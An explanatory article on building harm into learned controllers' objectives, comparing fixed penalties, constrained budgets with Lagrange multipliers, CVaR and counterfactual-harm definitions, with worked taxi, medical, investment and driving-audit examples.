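# Harm-averse objectives for learned control in driving, trading, rescue and industrial robotics

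## How harm is written into a learned controller's objective

A learned controller is a program that drives a car, trades shares or moves a robot arm using a rule it learned by trial and error, rather than rules an engineer wrote. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Anything the score leaves out has no influence on the result. If a delivery robot earns points for speed alone, and brushing past pedestrians is quicker than waiting for them, it will learn to brush past them. A designer who wants to prevent this has to account for harm in the objective, the quantity that training maximises, and decide how much speed, profit or finished work to give up to reduce that harm.

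The problem arises in autonomous driving, automated trading, search and rescue, and industrial robotics. Most of the research happens in simulators because, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents sometimes try dangerous things while they learn, which matters far less in a simulator than next to a person.

The *policy*, written π, is the rule the controller follows to choose an action in each situation. In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), the driving agent's policy takes in the surrounding traffic and outputs a target speed, a sideways shift and a time in which to complete the manoeuvre. The *reward* is the score for a single step, and the *return* R is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Many papers multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less than earlier ones. Traffic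 and markets are partly random, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return, E[R].

The objective tracks harm in a separate total, C. In the simplest version, each step adds 1 to C if something unsafe happened and 0 if not. Deciding what should count as harm is harder. Counterfactual harm, for example, compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action. For now, C counts collisions.

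In a hypothetical example, a driverless taxi can take either of two routes for the same trip. The fast route takes 10 minutes and ends in a collision once per 1,000 trips. The slow route takes 12 minutes and ends in a collision once per 10,000 trips. The return is minus the number of minutes the trip takes.

### A price on harm

The most direct approach subtracts a harm penalty from the return:

$$\max_\pi \; E[R - \lambda C]$$

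The harm weight λ is the number of units of performance worth giving up to avoid one unit of harm. For the taxi, it is measured in minutes per collision. An average fast trip then scores 10 + λ/1,000 minutes and an average slow trip 12 + λ/10,000, and the taxi takes the route with the lower score. Over 10,000 trips, the slow route takes 20,000 more minutes and avoids 9 collisions, so the two routes tie when λ is about 2,222 minutes per collision, or roughly a day and a half. The taxi always takes the fast route if λ is below that value and the slow route if it is above.

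The combined score is easy to implement, since any standard training algorithm can maximise it, but the penalty weight λ is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a release of simulated test environments, gives the example of a car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay enough, reckless driving becomes worth the fines. Ray and colleagues also warn that an agent under a severe penalty may learn nothing, and that no formula converts a safety requirement into the right penalty before training starts.

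The right λ also depends on the returns a controller earns. According to *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), simulated robots that earn high returns need a larger penalty before they respect a limit, but the same penalty can ruin the behaviour of a robot with low returns. Returns also grow during training, so a λ that suits a skilled controller may be too large for an untrained one, which then learns to avoid harm and ignore the task. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies that take in images and language, avoids a fixed penalty for a related reason, its sensitivity to a hand-picked weight.

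Finding a workable penalty weight usually takes repeated training. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) plots average speed against violations of comfort and keep-right rules for 50 randomly drawn settings of a driving agent's penalty weights, and concludes that proper settings are hard to find. The penalties covered only those rules, because a separate check on each action, much like a run-time filter, ruled out unsafe moves throughout. In an example outside control, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) report in *Position* that it took seven full training runs for a fixed penalty to produce a neural network with the required half of its connections removed, while a method that works from the requirement itself can do it in one.

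Their more serious objection is about accountability. A fixed penalty does not specify how much harm is acceptable, so lowering λ can look like routine tuning even though it relaxes the safety requirement, just as raising a legal limit would. They accept that a penalty may be the better choice where less harm is a preference and nobody has set a limit.

### A budget for harm

The alternative is to state the limit and let training find the best performance inside it:

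$$\max_\pi \; E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C] \le d$$

Here d is the harm budget. This set-up is called a constrained Markov decision process, and Ray and colleagues argued for making it the standard in safe reinforcement learning. One of their reasons is that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which reducing harm further is of no practical use. A budget sets such a point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding every further reduction at the same rate.

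Suppose the taxi's budget is 5 collisions per 10,000 trips. Always taking the fast route causes 10, which exceeds the budget, while always taking the slow route causes only 1. If the taxi takes the fast route on a fraction q of trips, it causes 10q + (1 − q) collisions per 10,000, and setting this equal to 5 gives q = 4/9. The best permitted policy therefore takes the fast route on 4 trips in 9, chosen at random, and averages 11.1 minutes per trip.

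The taxi's weighted coin toss is an instance of a general result. The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the optimal policy under constraints is randomised, in up to as many situations as there are constraints. With one budget, the taxi needs to toss a coin in at most one situation.

An operator might well refuse to pick a route by coin toss and want a single route. If a third route takes 11.5 minutes with 5 collisions per 10,000 trips, it is the quickest single route within the budget, but no fixed penalty will select it. The fast route scores better whenever λ is below 3,000, and the slow route does whenever λ is above 1,250, which together cover every value of λ. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same failure in a one-variable problem, where every possible coefficient gives a solution that either breaks the limit or is stricter than the limit requires and performs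 worse as a result. A fixed penalty can reach only compromises on the outer, convex edge of what is attainable.

Budgets have weaknesses too. This one limits an average, so it permits a bad week if good weeks make up for it. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a policy that stays within the limit on its training data may exceed it on new data. Someone must also define C correctly. Ray and colleagues address the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the harm tally. They answer, partly as conjecture, that a rule such as not striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, so it should carry over between tasks better than a reward does.

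### Turning the budget into a price

Most training algorithms maximise a single score and cannot handle a side condition. A Lagrange multiplier gets round this. It turns the budget back into a penalty, with a weight that moves during training:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_\pi \; E[R] - \lambda\,(E[C] - d)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The policy improves against the current λ, and then λ changes in proportion to the overspend:

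$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(E[C] - d)\big)$$

where η is a step size. Harm above budget raises the price of harm, and harm below budget lowers it. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the algorithm usually trains two estimators side by side, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future harm.

In the taxi example, suppose λ starts at zero, η is one million, and the taxi settles on its best route after every update. The fast route exceeds the collision budget by 5 per 10,000 trips, so λ rises in steps of 500 until it reaches 2,500. This is above 2,222, so the taxi switches to the slow route. It is now under the budget by 4 collisions per 10,000 trips, so λ drops by 400 to 2,100 and the taxi switches back. From then on, λ repeats a cycle of nine values: 2,500, 2,100, 2,600, 2,200, 2,700, 2,300, 1,900, 2,400 and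 2,000. Four of them are below 2,222, so the taxi takes the fast route 4 times in 9, which is the mix that meets the budget exactly.

But no single policy reached during training is that mix. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment gets a taxi that causes either twice the permitted harm or a fifth of it. Freezing λ at 2,222 does not help either, because at that value the fast route, the slow route and every mixture of them score the same −11.1. This explains how two results that seem to conflict can both be true. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 proof that the min-max problem has the same optimal value as the budget problem, and for the taxi both give 11.1 minutes. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives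 an example in which no weighted sum of rewards induces the policy the designer wants. The right λ can therefore give the optimal score without singling out the desired policy. The 2021 paper's remedy is to feed the current λ to the policy as an extra input and keep updating it while the controller operates, so that the cycling itself produces the mix.

Harm and the multiplier λ also oscillate in real training runs, though less regularly. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that the two are a quarter of a cycle out of phase and that harm frequently exceeds the limit. This happens because λ accumulates past harm above the limit, so it stays high for a while after harm has fallen. The paper proposes a fix borrowed from industrial process control, which adds terms for the current excess and for how fast harm is changing.

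Engineers are still working on how to update λ. Moving it straight to its exact best response would make things worse, because for a given policy the formula is linear in λ, so its minimum is at one end of the range: zero when harm is under budget and the maximum when it is over. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) propose an update that avoids this "bang-bang" response, and they report average harm within budget in all six of their test settings.

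### Scoring the worst outcomes

Penalty and budget both average over all trips, and an average can hide a rare disaster. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, give the example of a car that improves its mean travel time by accepting a small probability of collision. Their objective is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average result over the worst share α of outcomes. A smaller α means more caution. (Conventions differ, and 99% in one paper can denote the same tail as 1% in another.) The controller maximises

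$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[R] = \max_z \Big\{ z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, E[\max(z - R,\, 0)] \Big\}$$

where the best z marks the edge of the bad tail.

CVaR of the return still requires a penalty for collisions, because otherwise a crash would not appear in the return. With a penalty of 1,000 minutes, the fast route has the better average, at 11 minutes against 12.1. CVaR here averages only the worst 1% of trips, which is 100 out of every 10,000. On the fast route, 10 of those 100 are collisions that count as 1,010 minutes each and 90 are ordinary trips of 10 minutes, for an average of 110. On the slow route, one is a collision and 99 are ordinary, for an average of 22. The slow route is therefore much better under CVaR.

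Using the 1% tail weights each collision 100 times as heavily, so the collision penalty at which the taxi switches to the slow route falls from 2,222 minutes to about 22. With the penalty held at 1,000 minutes, the slow route scores better for any α below 45% until α gets close to 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000, the tail of either route consists entirely of collisions, and the fast route scores better again, at 1,010 minutes against 1,012. CVaR averages only the worst share of outcomes, so if both routes have enough disasters to fill that share, it doesn't reflect that one has ten times as many.

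Ray and colleagues reject risk measures on the return for a different reason. These measures mix safety with task performance, so a taxi that scores badly in its worst 1% of runs may have hit someone or just sat in traffic. One solution is to apply CVaR to the harm tally instead and set a limit on the result. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) allows CVaR in the objective, the constraints or both, and solves the resulting problem with Lagrange multipliers. Its CVaR covers the worst moments within runs, whereas the version used by Muni and colleagues covers the worst whole runs.

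CVaR is also harder to optimise than an average. Standard algorithms work step by step, calculating the value of a situation as the reward now plus the expected value of the next situation. The average over the worst 1% of runs can't be split up this way, because whether a run is among the worst depends on everything that has happened so far. The usual fix is to add a running total of past reward to what the policy observes. Other methods use distributional critics, which estimate the full distribution of returns.

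### The trade-off curve and what to record

Each value of λ, d or α gives a combination of harm and performance. The trade-off curve shows the best performance attainable at each level of harm. For the taxi, it is a straight line from 12 minutes at 1 collision per 10,000 trips to 10 minutes at 10 collisions per 10,000 trips, and its slope is the 2,222 minutes per collision found earlier. In general, the slope at a point is the performance lost per unit of harm avoided, so reducing harm sacrifices more performance where the curve is steep than where it is flat.

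Spoor and colleagues measured such curves of return against harm for eight simulated robot tasks. They trained controllers at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, ten times at each value from different random starts. The shapes varied a good deal. In a task where a robot circles inside a boundary, return fell sharply when harm was pushed below about 20 units, but allowing more harm above 20 added almost no return. A button-pressing task gave a nearly constant slope. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the curve was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that. The return lost by reducing harm therefore depends on the task and the level of harm, and Spoor and colleagues recommend testing any method at several harm limits.

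Their tables also show that return alone can mislead. In a task of steering to a goal past hazards, with a harm limit of 10, the plain multiplier update had an average return of 6.6 and harm of 9.1. The version with the process-control terms had more than three times the return, at 22.3, but its harm was 27.5, nearly three times the limit. A method that meets the limit on average over repeated trainings can also still produce individual controllers that break it.

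Ray and colleagues found the same pattern across 18 simulated environments. They scaled the results so that a standard algorithm with no harm term scored 1 on both return and harm above budget. Adding a Lagrange multiplier cut the harm above budget to 0.026 but also cut the return to 0.24, so ranking the two algorithms by return alone would favor the more harmful one.

Including the penalty in the reward does not solve this. If a collision counts as 1,000 minutes, a taxi that takes 9 minutes and crashes 1.5 times per 1,000 trips scores −10.5. It beats the fast route's score of −11 despite crashing 50% more often. A higher average reward shows that a controller does better under the designer's weighting of time against collisions, and a gain in speed can offset an increase in harm.

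So any comparison needs to report harm in its own units, such as collisions per trip or money lost, along with time or profit, since caution usually makes trips slower or trading less profitable. It also needs to report task completion separately, because a taxi that cancels every trip takes no time and hits nobody. The penalty formula above gives that taxi a perfect score of zero, which is better than either route at any λ.

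The harm figure must also be based on enough trips. If the fast route averages one collision per 1,000 trips, there is a 37% chance of no collisions in 1,000 trips, so a clean record over that many trips does little to distinguish it from a route ten times safer.

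## Harm and risk told apart: the investment assistant and the drug dose

A count of collisions includes crashes that would have happened whatever the controller did. A designer may want to penalize the controller only for the crashes it caused. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes a definition that does this by measuring harm against a default action, such as not treating a patient or leaving an investment alone. Its examples are calculations on small models, and none involves a controller that learned by trial and error.

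### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments 80% of patients live, so an objective that counts survivors scores them equally. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because every patient who dies after it would also have died untreated.

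In the example, each patient has three independent traits. Half of all patients would survive the disease untreated, 40% do not respond to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. The only patients who die after treatment 1 are non-responders who would have died anyway, so its expected harm is zero. After treatment 2, every allergic patient dies, and half of them would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or one patient in ten.

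In the general formula, U is the person's utility (a number for how well off they are), a is the action taken, ā is the default action, x is the situation and y is the outcome. The counterfactual harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = E\big[\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, Y_{\bar a}) - U(a,x,y)\} \,\big|\, a,x,y\big]$$

where $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced in the same case. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit b, and the gain in expected utility over the default is then the difference between the two:

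$$E[U \mid a] - E[U \mid \bar a] = E[b \mid a] - E[h \mid a]$$

With survival worth 1 and death worth 0, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both add 0.3 to the untreated survival rate of 0.5. Anyone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept more harm whenever it comes with equal extra benefit. The harm-penalised utility removes this indifference:

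$$V = U - \lambda h$$

λ is the harm weight. Harm already lowers U once, so each unit of harm has to bring 1 + λ units of benefit to be worth accepting. Treatment 1 scores higher for any λ above zero. If treatment 2 were the only one available, it would score 0.8 − 0.1λ against 0.5 for no treatment, so a doctor following this rule would use it only for λ below 3.

### Alice's investment

An older way of being careful in finance is to penalise the variance of returns, as trading programs that sell large blocks of shares often do. Variance measures how widely outcomes spread, whatever the cause. Richens and colleagues use an investment example to show how much penalising it can differ from avoiding harm.

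Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return Y with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default action is to leave the investment unchanged (K = 1).

An assistant that maximises the expected return picks K = 20, which returns $2,000 on average. If Alice would have lost $100 without the assistant, she now loses $2,000.

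A variance-averse assistant maximises E[Y] − β Var[Y], where β is the variance weight. Its options score as follows:

- multiplying by K: 100K − 10,000βK², which peaks at K = 1/(200β) with a score of 1/(4β)
- the trade: 110 − 10,000β
- cancelling: 80

The peak lies beyond the limit for β below 0.00025, so the assistant stops at K = 20. The trade beats cancelling only if β is below 0.003, and it beats the best multiple only if β is between about 0.0032 and 0.0078. No β satisfies both conditions, so this assistant never takes the free $10. It switches from multiplying to cancelling when 1/(4β) falls to 80, at β = 0.003125. The paper's main text gives this value as 0.0032, but its appendix has the exact value.

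When β is just below the switch, the assistant multiplies Alice's original stake by K = 1.6. A tiny increase in β makes it cancel her investment, leaving her with $20 less on average than if it had done nothing. The trade leaves the variance of her return at 10,000, and the objective penalizes all of it, even though Alice would have faced the same variance without the assistant. At the switch this penalty is $31.25, which is more than the $30 by which the trade beats cancelling.

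This result depends partly on which options the assistant has. The trade has the same variance as leaving the investment alone and pays $10 more, so a variance-averse assistant always prefers it to doing nothing. Without the option to multiply, the assistant would take the trade for any β below 0.003 and would still prefer to cancel at higher β.

A harm-averse assistant maximises E[Y] − λE[h]. The trade does no harm, since it leaves Alice $10 better off in every case. Cancelling deprives her of any return above $80, an expected harm of about $51, so this assistant never cancels. Multiplying her investment by K > 1 hurts her only when the return is negative, about 16% of the time, and the expected harm is $8.33 × (K − 1). The assistant chooses K = 20 when λ is below about 11.9 and the trade when λ is above that.

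The harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return, but it isn't prudent in the ordinary sense. Even with λ = 10, a seemingly heavy weight on harm, it multiplies her stake by 20. Someone who could not afford to lose $2,000 would want U to reflect that, or would also want a limit on the worst outcomes, such as CVaR.

### The drug dose and the price of caution

The paper's other worked example is aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. A model that other researchers fitted to pooled randomised trials predicts how much a daily dose improves patients' symptoms, in points on a standard psychiatric scale. The default action is a dose of zero, and harm means that a patient does worse than they would have without the drug. Richens and colleagues calculate that the most effective dose is 19.3 mg a day. A lower dose can cut expected harm by 50% while giving up 0.2% of the effect, or by 90% while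 giving up only 2%.

The model's published parameters are enough to work out what each milligram does:

| Dose (mg/day) | Average effect (points) | Effect lost | Expected harm (points) | Harm avoided | Effect lost per unit of harm avoided, last 1 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 | 10.40 | – | 0.0052 | – | – |
| 18.3 | 10.38 | 0.2% | 0.0026 | 51% | 9 |
| 17.3 | 10.31 | 0.9% | 0.0012 | 77% | 50 |
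| 16.3 | 10.19 | 2.0% | 0.0005 | 90% | 170 |

The effect lost grows roughly as the square of the reduction in dose (1, 4, 9), as happens near any smooth peak. The curve is flat at the top, so a small step δ away from the highest-performing action reduces performance by about ½κδ², where κ measures how sharply the curve bends. Harm usually has no peak or trough at the same place, so it falls roughly in proportion to the step, by mδ, where m is its slope. With a harm weight of λ, the best step is δ = λm/κ. It gives up λ²m²/2κ of performance and avoids λm²/κ of harm, which is λ/2 units of performance per unit of harm. This ratio approaches zero as λ does, so a controller tuned purely for performance can usually make a first small reduction in harm with very little loss of performance.

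The headline figure, a 90% cut in harm for a 2% loss of effect, makes the later dose reductions look better than they are, because the two percentages are of very different quantities. The effect is about 10 points and the expected harm is about 0.005. Cutting the dose to 16.3 mg gives up 0.21 points of effect to avoid 0.0047 points of harm, a ratio of about 44 to 1, which is worthwhile only if harm is weighted heavily. Richens and colleagues argue that a large λ suits medicine, where the expected benefit has to exceed the harm by a wide margin. Their own λ of 100 lowers the dose to 17.3 mg. This fits the table, since cutting another milligram would give up 170 points of effect for each point of harm avoided.

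The harm figure is also fragile because it depends on the far tail of a fitted bell curve. Under the model, only about 4 patients in 1,000 do worse on 19.3 mg than without the drug. Utility is the symptom score alone, so it leaves out side effects. Nobody has treated patients at doses chosen this way.

The argument that the first small reductions in harm sacrifice little benefit fails when no small reductions are available. If the choice is treatment 2 or nothing, avoiding 0.1 of harm lowers survival by 0.3. The argument also fails when the best action is at a limit rather than a smooth peak. Alice's return keeps rising up to K = 20, so each reduction of K by 1 costs $100 and avoids $8.33 of expected harm, or $12 per dollar of harm avoided, starting with the first reduction. The taxi with two routes has the same problem, since it loses a constant 2,222 minutes for each collision avoided.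 Finally, the argument requires small changes to affect harm. If a robot arm injures people at any speed above some threshold, slowing it slightly doesn't prevent injuries while it stays above that threshold.

### What outcome data can't settle

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the action, the situation and the outcome. A fine per collision is factual, because it is the same whether or not the crash would have happened anyway. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their main theorem is that for any factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise can make maximising that objective lead to a strictly harmful action, even after retraining under the new conditions. Maximising the harm-penalised utility never leads to a strictly harmful action when λ is above zero.

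The theorem needs a mild condition. There must be a default action and at least two others, and each action's best outcome must be better for the person than the others' worst outcomes. Otherwise the choice would not depend on outcomes.

The two treatments show why the theorem holds. Trial data show how many patients die under each option, but not whether the same patients die. Suppose the allergy to treatment 2 affects only patients who would have died untreated. The treatment still has an 80% recovery rate, but its harm is zero. If the allergy affects only patients who would have lived, its harm is 0.2. Treatment 1 could also have a harm anywhere from zero to 0.2 if it killed some patients and cured others. So treatment 1 is more harmful in one possible world and treatment 2 in another, but every trial would give the same results in both. A factual objective has to score the treatments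 the same way in both worlds, so it can't reliably avoid the more harmful treatment. A designer could add a penalty for deaths after treatment 2, but it would push doctors towards treatment 1 even in the world where treatment 1 is more harmful.

The theorem proves that at least one such change exists for each objective by constructing one. It doesn't show how likely a driving or trading system is to encounter such a change, or how much extra harm would follow. A factual penalty could work well for years in a setting where the link between actions and outcomes stays stable.

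If outcome data can't show who would have lived, measuring harm under this definition requires a causal model, and the result is only as accurate as that model. The figures of 0 and 0.1 for the two treatments came from the three assumed traits. Richens and colleagues concede that a full causal model is unlikely to be available in complex domains, and suggest penalising an upper bound on harm instead. With two possible outcomes, harm can't exceed either the share of people who would do well under the default or the share who do badly under the action. For both treatments this bound is 0.2. Penalising the bound is safe, but it doesn't distinguish between the treatments.

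Harm is easier to estimate for controllers that train in simulation, because a simulator is itself a causal model. An engineer can run the same traffic twice from the same random seed, once with the controller's action and once with the default, and take the difference in outcomes, which is impossible on a real road. The comparison still assumes that the simulated drivers react as real ones would.

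Observing a finished system doesn't solve the problem. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what an observer can infer about an AI system that chooses actions using an internal model of the world. In one of their examples, two internal models are consistent with everything an observer has seen of a medical system, but imply opposite treatments once a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure. They report that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone how much harm a system's decisions cause according to its internal model. The result is theoretical, but it means that a good record in testing does not prove that a controller takes counterfactual harm into account.

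### Harm compared with what?

The definition also needs a default action, and the harm can depend heavily on which one is chosen. Suppose a patient with the disease gets no treatment. If a passer-by failed to treat them, the natural default is no treatment, so the harm is zero by definition. If a doctor failed to treat them when guidelines called for treatment 1, that treatment is the default, and the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the share of patients who would have died untreated but respond to treatment 1.

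Richens and colleagues regard the need to choose a default as a normal feature of comparisons. Researchers running a drug trial also have to specify what the drug is compared with, because the definition of a treatment effect doesn't determine the control group. The argument is logically reasonable, but it leaves the designer of a controller with an important decision, because whatever default the designer picks, the controller can follow it without penalty.

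Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object to this in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medication and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the illness. If standard care is the default, the formula gives zero harm, even though the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that an action is trivially harmless compared with itself, and that the way to assess what the drug did to the patient is to compare it with no drug.

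*Quantifying Harm*, a companion paper by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), also criticises that default. If no treatment is the baseline, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so a rule that only minimises harm ranks that doctor above one who uses treatment 2 and saves many more lives. This is a serious problem for such a rule. It is less serious for the harm-penalised utility, which ranks treating nobody above treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. Still, a large harm weight combined with a do-nothing default will push a controller towards doing nothing.

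Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome that leaves them below that level instead of a better one. To decide what caused the outcome, they allow some facts of the case to stay fixed while the action changes, and they consider every available alternative, whereas Richens and colleagues consider only the default action.

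Their main example is a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car on a motorway. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, and the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob much less than hitting the stationary car would have. Utility is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car.

If the default action is to carry on, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of zero and a benefit of 0.5. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car did harm Bob, because if we hold fixed the fact that he never hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt without the swerve. But they add a category of strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse, so the manufacturer can argue that the swerve was justified. Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have steered around the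 obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as an option, the swerve is a strict harm. The formula of Richens and colleagues also gives a positive harm, of 0.5, if the default action is to alert Bob. On either account, whether Bob or the manufacturer is right depends on which options the car really had.

The distinction between harm and strict harm matters a lot when a controller has to minimise harm. Beckers and colleagues measure harm as the gap between the actual utility and either the default utility or that of the better alternative, whichever is lower. They leave strict harm out of that paper for simplicity, but note that a strict version is possible. In the model where the car can only swerve or carry on, and the default utility is 1, swerving has a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Carrying on also has a harm of 0.5, because the only alternative was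 hitting the fence. A controller that minimised this quantity would be indifferent between the fence and the far worse crash. The strict version sets the harm of swerving to zero, so the controller would correctly choose to swerve.

Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default utility and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% are patients who die after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2. This account avoids rewarding inaction, because treating nobody harms 46% of patients by the same method. Of those who die untreated, 92% would have responded to at least one of the treatments.

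Richens and colleagues answer that the 16% isn't harm in the usual medical sense. Doctors would call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, and harmful only if it did worse than no treatment. Richens and colleagues also argue that under the rival definition, some harmless choices count as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But if we change the officer's choice while holding fixed that the first sniper doesn't shoot, the soldier survives, so under the rival definition the officer harmed him.

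Their practical objection probably matters more for controllers. The rival definition requires a search through alternative actions and combinations of fixed facts, which takes too long when there are many variables. Richens and colleagues say it can't handle even their dose model, where the dose can take any value. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is intractable but expect real cases to involve few variables. That may be true of an inquiry into one crash, but it is much less plausible for a controller that chooses speeds and steering angles many times a second. A single comparison with a default is far easier to compute.

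Neither definition settles how to treat very small probabilities. Beckers and colleagues imagine a manufacturer choosing the speed of its driverless cars. At the speed limit, a trip has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, and at 80% of the limit the chance is half that. If death is a million times as bad as arriving slightly late is good, both expected utility and expected harm favour the slower car, but most people in the example would rather buy the faster one. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce that preference by rounding the tiny probabilities down to zero. This may describe how a driver thinks about one trip, but for a fleet that makes a billion trips, it would ignore a difference of about 500 deaths.

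## Collision penalties in nineteen driving studies

Researchers who train driving programs usually include harm in the objective as a fixed penalty for each collision. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) checked whether the penalties in published studies were large enough to make sense in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. They did this by calculating from the reward functions, without any real or simulated driving.

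In an audit first posted in 2021, Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, dating from 2017 to 2020. Thirteen were all they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and the other six came from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked 10 for close study. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a run, so they asked the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

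### Crashing halfway or staying parked

One check compares a run in which the car drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination with a run in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. One of the 10 papers studied a task in which collisions appear to be impossible, which leaves nine reward functions to test. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher.

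The reward function published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, it deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, which is what the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a 1 km route, crashing halfway scores 501, staying parked scores 0 and arriving scores 1,003. The crash ends the run, so the car misses the points for the second half but keeps those from the first.

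A penalty that looks large can fail the same check. Another of the seven functions deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but also pays the car its speed in km/h every tenth of a second. At 60 km/h this comes to 600 points a second, so the fine equals a sixth of a second of driving. (One of the seven was written for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it.)

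### The accident rate an objective accepts

The two remaining functions prefer parking to a certain crash, but a real trip carries only a chance of one. The next check finds the indifference point, the accident rate at which an objective scores driving and staying parked as equally good. If a trip succeeds with probability p, and G is the return of each kind of run, the two options tie when

$$G_{\text{park}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

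Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

$$n = \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{park}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{park}}}$$

The numerator is how much a crash loses compared with parking, and the denominator is how much an arrival gains. A crash happens halfway along the route, so on a route of L km the car covers n full routes and half of another, or (n + ½)L km, per collision. This distance is greater for a stricter objective.

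The simpler of the two functions comes from a 2018 study of turns at junctions. It deducts 0.01 points for every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a 20 m path that takes 4 seconds, so a successful turn scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1. A car that made about five successful turns per crash (n = 9.1/1.8), or drove 0.11 km per collision, would therefore score about as well as one that always waited.

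The time penalty in this objective encourages more reckless driving, because waiting also loses points. The same study allowed 60 seconds at junctions with a blocked view. If the crossing still takes 4 seconds, waiting now scores −3, and fewer than two successful turns per crash are enough to make driving the better choice.

The other function, from a 2019 study of driving through crowds, has an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. (The audit's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, but the 1.02 km figure requires about −2,342, which is what the study's formula gives.) For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US would crash by multiplying that age group's crash risk by 37. Under the strictest of the nine objectives, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that estimate would still be acceptable.

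The comparison is rough because the human figures count only police-reported crashes and average over many easy kilometres, while the simulated routes consist of junctions and crowds. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all the studies used it. But these details can't explain a 2,000-fold gap, and discounting would make the seven failures worse, since the points for driving come before the crash.

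### A penalty for one collision per 500,000 km

Running the test backwards gives the penalty that a chosen accident rate requires. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, spread evenly over the distance, staying parked earns 0, and the designer wants driving to be worthwhile only if the car averages at least 500,000 km per collision. This target is purely illustrative. Between collisions the car earns 10 points per km for 500,000 km, so the penalty that cancels those earnings is

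$$10 \times 500{,}000 = 5{,}000{,}000 \text{ points}$$

The harm weight λ is then 5 million points per collision, equal to the reward from 50,000 trips. Whenever parking scores zero and the reward is proportional to distance, the indifference point is the collision penalty divided by the reward per kilometre.

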